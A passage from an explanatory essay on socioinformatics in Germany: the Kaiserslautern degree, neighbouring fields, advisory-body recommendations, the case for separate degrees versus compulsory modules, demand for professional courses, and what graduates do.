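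The effect graph in the 2021 textbook is now the closest thing the field has to its own method, although Krafft adapted it from Vester's model.

### Training, publications and posts

Training is the field's best claim to be a discipline. Kaiserslautern has two degrees and a textbook, and at least one other German institution teaches the subject by name. THWS's *Modulhandbuch Bachelor Digitale Gesellschaft (B. Sc.)* (2025), the course handbook for a degree in "digital society" at Würzburg-Schweinfurt, includes a compulsory 5-credit introduction to socioinformatics in the first semester and a module on topics in socioinformatics in the third. The introduction's reading list consists of the 2021 textbook and a popular book on AI that Zweig published in 2023.

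The content is rather different from Kaiserslautern's, though. Students learn about user-centred design, software for group work, and how new technologies spread and gain acceptance. The module description doesn't mention effect graphs or network analysis, so the name seems to have spread more widely than the method.

The Algorithm Accountability Lab's online publication list includes two recent papers with "socioinformatic" in the title, one from 2024 on explaining the decisions of AI systems and one from 2025 on why user-written fact checks on the platform X are less effective than the company claims. But much of the group's work appears in journals for other fields, such as *Minds and Machines*, *Regulation & Governance* and *Computer Law & Security Review*. Philosophers and lawyers can therefore check it, though nobody can follow socioinformatics by reading one or two journals.

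Socioinformatics appears in the titles of some professorships but not others. Zweig's chair shares its name with her lab, not with the degree. The headline of Klee's *Auszeichnung für Katharina Zweig* (2022), a press release about the Abt Jerusalem Prize, calls her professor of complex networks and socioinformatics, but the text omits socioinformatics from her title. Nicholas Müller, who teaches the introductory course at Würzburg-Schweinfurt, has a professorship with socioinformatics in its title.

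Official statistics also indicate how established a subject is. The Federal Statistical Office, which supplied the figures in the Wissenschaftsrat's *Perspektiven der Informatik in Deutschland* (2020), counts bioinformatics and medical informatics separately, although each has only about 1% of computing students. It has no separate category for socioinformatics, which probably helps explain why enrolment figures are hard to find.

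Socioinformatics is better described as an interdisciplinary field with its own degree than as a discipline. A degree can be good even if its subject is not a discipline, but its graduates will have to explain the name to employers.

### Neighbouring fields

The oldest related field in Germany is computer science and society (*Informatik und Gesellschaft*), which is usually taught as a course within a computing degree. It is still active, and Kienle and Kunau's *Informatik & Gesellschaft* (2025) is a recent textbook. Socioinformatics draws a good deal on this field. Burger and colleagues take their account of socio-technical systems from an earlier book by Kienle and Kunau, and one of ASIIN's five reviewers, Jürgen Friedrich of Bremen, had co-edited a textbook on the subject in the 1990s. Kaiserslautern's main innovation was to give the subject much more time and add formal modelling.

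The American researcher Rob Kling gave social informatics its best-known definition, as the study of the design, uses and consequences of information technology in its institutional and cultural contexts. Sanfilippo and Fichman (2014), in *The Evolution of Social Informatics Research (1984-2013)*, trace the field to studies that Kling and Suzanne Iacono made of computers in workplaces and schools. Kling and Iacono found, for example, that new systems often strengthened people who already had power, because they could steer how an organisation introduced the systems.

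Social informatics has never had a single overarching theory either, and its researchers disagreed from the start about what to call it. Shared vocabulary and recurring findings held it together. This suggests that a field can do useful work for 30 years without the unified theory that Kaiserslautern lacked in 2013. But social informatics was most coherent when Kling's influence was strongest, and it diversified after his death in 2003. Sanfilippo and Fichman raise the possibility of its extinction. The German field may face a similar risk because so much of it depends on Zweig.

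At Siegen, Volker Wulf's group uses the name socio-informatics for a practice-based approach. Its researchers study how people do something, design technology for them, and then observe how those people adapt it to their own purposes. *Socio-Informatics* (2018), a book from this circle, includes case studies on GPS monitoring for people who wander and on technology for firefighters. Such studies give detailed knowledge of a few settings, but it is harder to predict from them what will happen elsewhere. One chapter addresses this by comparing two firefighting projects to see what carries over. Relations with Kaiserslautern have been friendly, and Volkmar Pipek and Markus Rohde of Siegen co-edited the 2014 proceedings.

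Computational social science mostly works in the opposite direction, using computing to study society. The table shows how each field might approach the essay-grading software from Zweig's textbook.

| Field | Main activity | Possible study of essay-grading software |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and society | Teaching computer scientists about the effects of their work | Discuss with future programmers what they owe to candidates |
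| Social informatics | Studying how organisations use technology in practice | Observe how a university uses the marks and who gains influence |
| Practice-based socio-informatics | Designing technology around what people do | Build a grading tool with teachers and follow how they use it |
| Computational social science | Studying society with computing methods | Analyse thousands of essays for changes in how candidates write |
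| Socioinformatics at Kaiserslautern | Modelling how software and people affect each other | Draw an effect graph to predict how candidates will game the marks |

The boundaries are loose in practice. The TikTok thesis, for example, would be just as suitable for a student of computational social science.

### Is the degree unique in Germany?

RPTU writes that the degree is "unique within Germany" to date, and the lab's page makes the same claim. ASIIN's reviewers were a little more careful in 2013, writing that few such degrees existed and that Kaiserslautern was more or less breaking new ground in Germany.

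The university's own research doesn't fully support the claim. In December 2016 Burger and colleagues searched for similar degrees taught in German or English and found eight, in Germany, Austria, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. Half were for beginners and half were further education. They called Kaiserslautern's offer "almost exclusive", which is more accurate.

At least two similar degrees now exist. The Würzburg-Schweinfurt degree combines programming, software development and AI with law, philosophy, economics and several psychology courses. The other, Computational Social Science at Universität Koblenz, is in the same state as Kaiserslautern. The *Prüfungsordnung für die Prüfung im Bachelorstudiengang Computational Social Science* (2023) divides that bachelor's into 30 credit points for psychology or sociology, 29 for mathematics and research methods, 30 for computer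 science, 31 for computational social science itself, 30 for optional modules, and 30 for key skills and the thesis. Students also do a 360-hour internship.

Koblenz students take less than half as much computer science as those in Kaiserslautern, but they have to study one social subject in much more depth. Both degrees devote about the same number of points to combining the subjects, roughly 28 in Kaiserslautern.

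The claim is therefore fair if it refers to a full degree called socioinformatics, or to this mixture with its large share of software development. But students can also learn to combine computing and social science elsewhere in Germany.

### What advisory bodies recommend

The Wissenschaftsrat, or German Science and Humanities Council, advises the federal and state governments on science and universities. Its 2020 report on computing recommends four complementary measures: some separate degrees on computing and society, a compulsory module on socio-technical questions for computing students, computing courses for students of other subjects, and further education for people in work. The report names socioinformatics as an example of a new and uncommon degree, but doesn't mention it in the summary of recommendations.

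The four do compete for staff. Between the winters of 2009/10 and 2018/19 the number of computing students rose by almost 75%, but the number of professors did not keep up. A lecturer who teaches in a small specialised degree has less time for a course that every computing student takes.

The GI has accepted that computing degrees will differ. According to the Wissenschaftsrat, the GI sorted them into three types in its 2016 recommendations because there were so many interdisciplinary degrees with different shares of computing. In its ethical guidelines, the GI also asks members who teach to prepare students for their individual and shared responsibility, which applies to ordinary computing degrees as much as to special ones.

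Zweig had a more direct route into politics from 2018 to 2020, when she sat on the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI as one of 19 outside experts alongside 19 members of parliament. Her appointment shows that politicians valued her advice, but it isn't evidence that the commission wanted more degrees like the one she founded.

### A separate degree or a course for everyone?

The best argument for a separate degree is that students need several years to learn to program, understand some law and economics, and practise using them together. A broad range of degrees may also bring new people into computing. Women made up 21% of all computing students in 2018/19, but 45% in medical informatics, 41% in bioinformatics and 33% in media informatics. The Wissenschaftsrat concludes that combining computing with certain other subjects can make it more attractive to women. Kaiserslautern hoped for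 the same effect, though these figures do not show that adding social science would attract women as well as adding medicine does.

The main weakness of a separate degree is scale. Germany had about 227,000 computing students in 2018/19. If both Kaiserslautern degrees filled all their places every year, together they would have about 250 students, or roughly one in 900 computing students. Most people who build software with large social effects will have taken a different degree. The Wissenschaftsrat also wants separate degrees only "to some extent", and warns against ranges of courses that become arbitrary or too specialised.

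A compulsory module would reach far more of these people. A typical module of 5 points could teach students that candidates may game an essay grader, but it is too short to teach them to measure how many do. Students may also see it as a distraction from their real subject. Janet Siegmund and Sven Apel hint at this in the title of their chapter in the 2014 proceedings, an experience report on teaching computing students about the human factor and getting them "to care".

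If a university can fund only the degree or the compulsory module, the module is probably the better choice, because a modest improvement for every computing student is likely to do more than a large one for so few. Small degrees are still useful, since somebody has to develop the material and train people to teach it. Würzburg-Schweinfurt, for example, uses the Kaiserslautern textbook.

### Teaching computing to social scientists

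Someone who already knows how to design a survey or analyse an institution could instead learn to program. The Wissenschaftsrat recommends that computing departments teach students of other subjects on a large scale, and asks universities to budget for the extra work. Koblenz goes further and offers a degree that gives social science and computing equal weight.

This conflicts with Zweig's view that only trained computer scientists can judge what an algorithm's results mean. That view is too strict, but there is a real danger that social scientists learn to run a program without learning when its results are unreliable. The Wissenschaftsrat has a similar worry, that computing professorships in other departments can lower the quality of research and slow the exchange of new methods. It suggests that such professors also belong to the computer science department.

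Generative AI makes this route easier, since a sociologist can now get a working program by describing it in ordinary language. Someone still has to know whether the program measures the right thing, which favours people who understand both the method and the social question. But there is now less reason for them to spend so much of their education on programming.

### Courses for people in work

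Many of the people who choose software for courts, schools or personnel departments finished their education long ago. The Wissenschaftsrat therefore recommends specialised courses for professionals and degrees with flexible times and places. Kaiserslautern planned three certificates, worth 30 points each, in the foundations of socioinformatics, formal models, and data mining and machine learning. The first would begin with a 10-point module on either social research methods or basic computing, apparently so that participants could learn whichever they lacked.

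The weakness of this option is uncertain demand. Burger and colleagues estimated the number of eligible people by scaling up results from a telephone survey in November and December 2016. They selected the 101 of 521 respondents whose jobs were even remotely connected with computing, the social sciences or the humanities. They then excluded people in occupations such as social work and theology, and people who could not meet the entry requirements, which left 31.

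Only eight of the 31 said they might take a university course of any kind in the next five years. Scaled up in the same way, that is about 38,000 people in a region with 2.5 million of working age. Because this estimate rests on only eight respondents, the true number could easily be half or double that. The estimate also overstates demand for the certificates, since the question was about further education in general. Price was a further limit, as ten of the 31 would pay at most €3,000 of their own money for a master's, and another ten at most €5,000.

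The team prepared a questionnaire about socioinformatics itself and advertised it with postcards at re:publica, a large conference on digital society, in May 2017. So few people answered that the team planned to repeat it. Postcards are easy to ignore at a busy conference, so this is only weak evidence of low interest. In interviews with employers, small and medium-sized firms found the field hard to grasp, and employers associated it with a need for social skills, which is not what the word means.

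It isn't clear whether the certificate courses ever opened. Demand may have changed since then. An EU rule that took effect in February 2025 required organisations using AI systems to make sure their staff understood those systems well enough, although the European Commission proposed softening it that November. A short course would meet such a need more easily than three certificates that take three years at the normal pace.

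### What graduates do

RPTU reports that most graduates go into software development. It says they are in high demand in politics, public administration and business, and could also advise government agencies, audit AI systems or help companies introduce new technology. It gives no figures, so nobody outside the university can tell how large that majority is or how many graduates assess technology for a living.

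This outcome is unsurprising, because the degree teaches software development most thoroughly and employers know what a developer is. It also fits one of Zweig's aims, since a developer who foresees how users will respond can prevent harm before anyone needs an assessment. But if these graduates do the same work as ordinary computer scientists, the social subjects have made little difference to their jobs.

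Generative AI makes the question more pressing. RPTU's prospectus now opens with language models such as ChatGPT and lists the development of large software systems among their uses. The university is therefore advertising the degree with a technology that is changing its graduates' most common job. It argues that understanding these developments takes more than technical knowledge. Zweig had raised a similar idea in June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, when she used a lecture title to ask whether the age of AI is also an age of the humanities and social sciences. If AI takes over more of the programming, employers may pay more for people who can decide what software should do and notice when it causes harm, or they may simply hire fewer beginners. To find out, RPTU could ask its socioinformatics graduates, and computer scientists who graduated in the same years, how often they use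 law, sociology or psychology at work.
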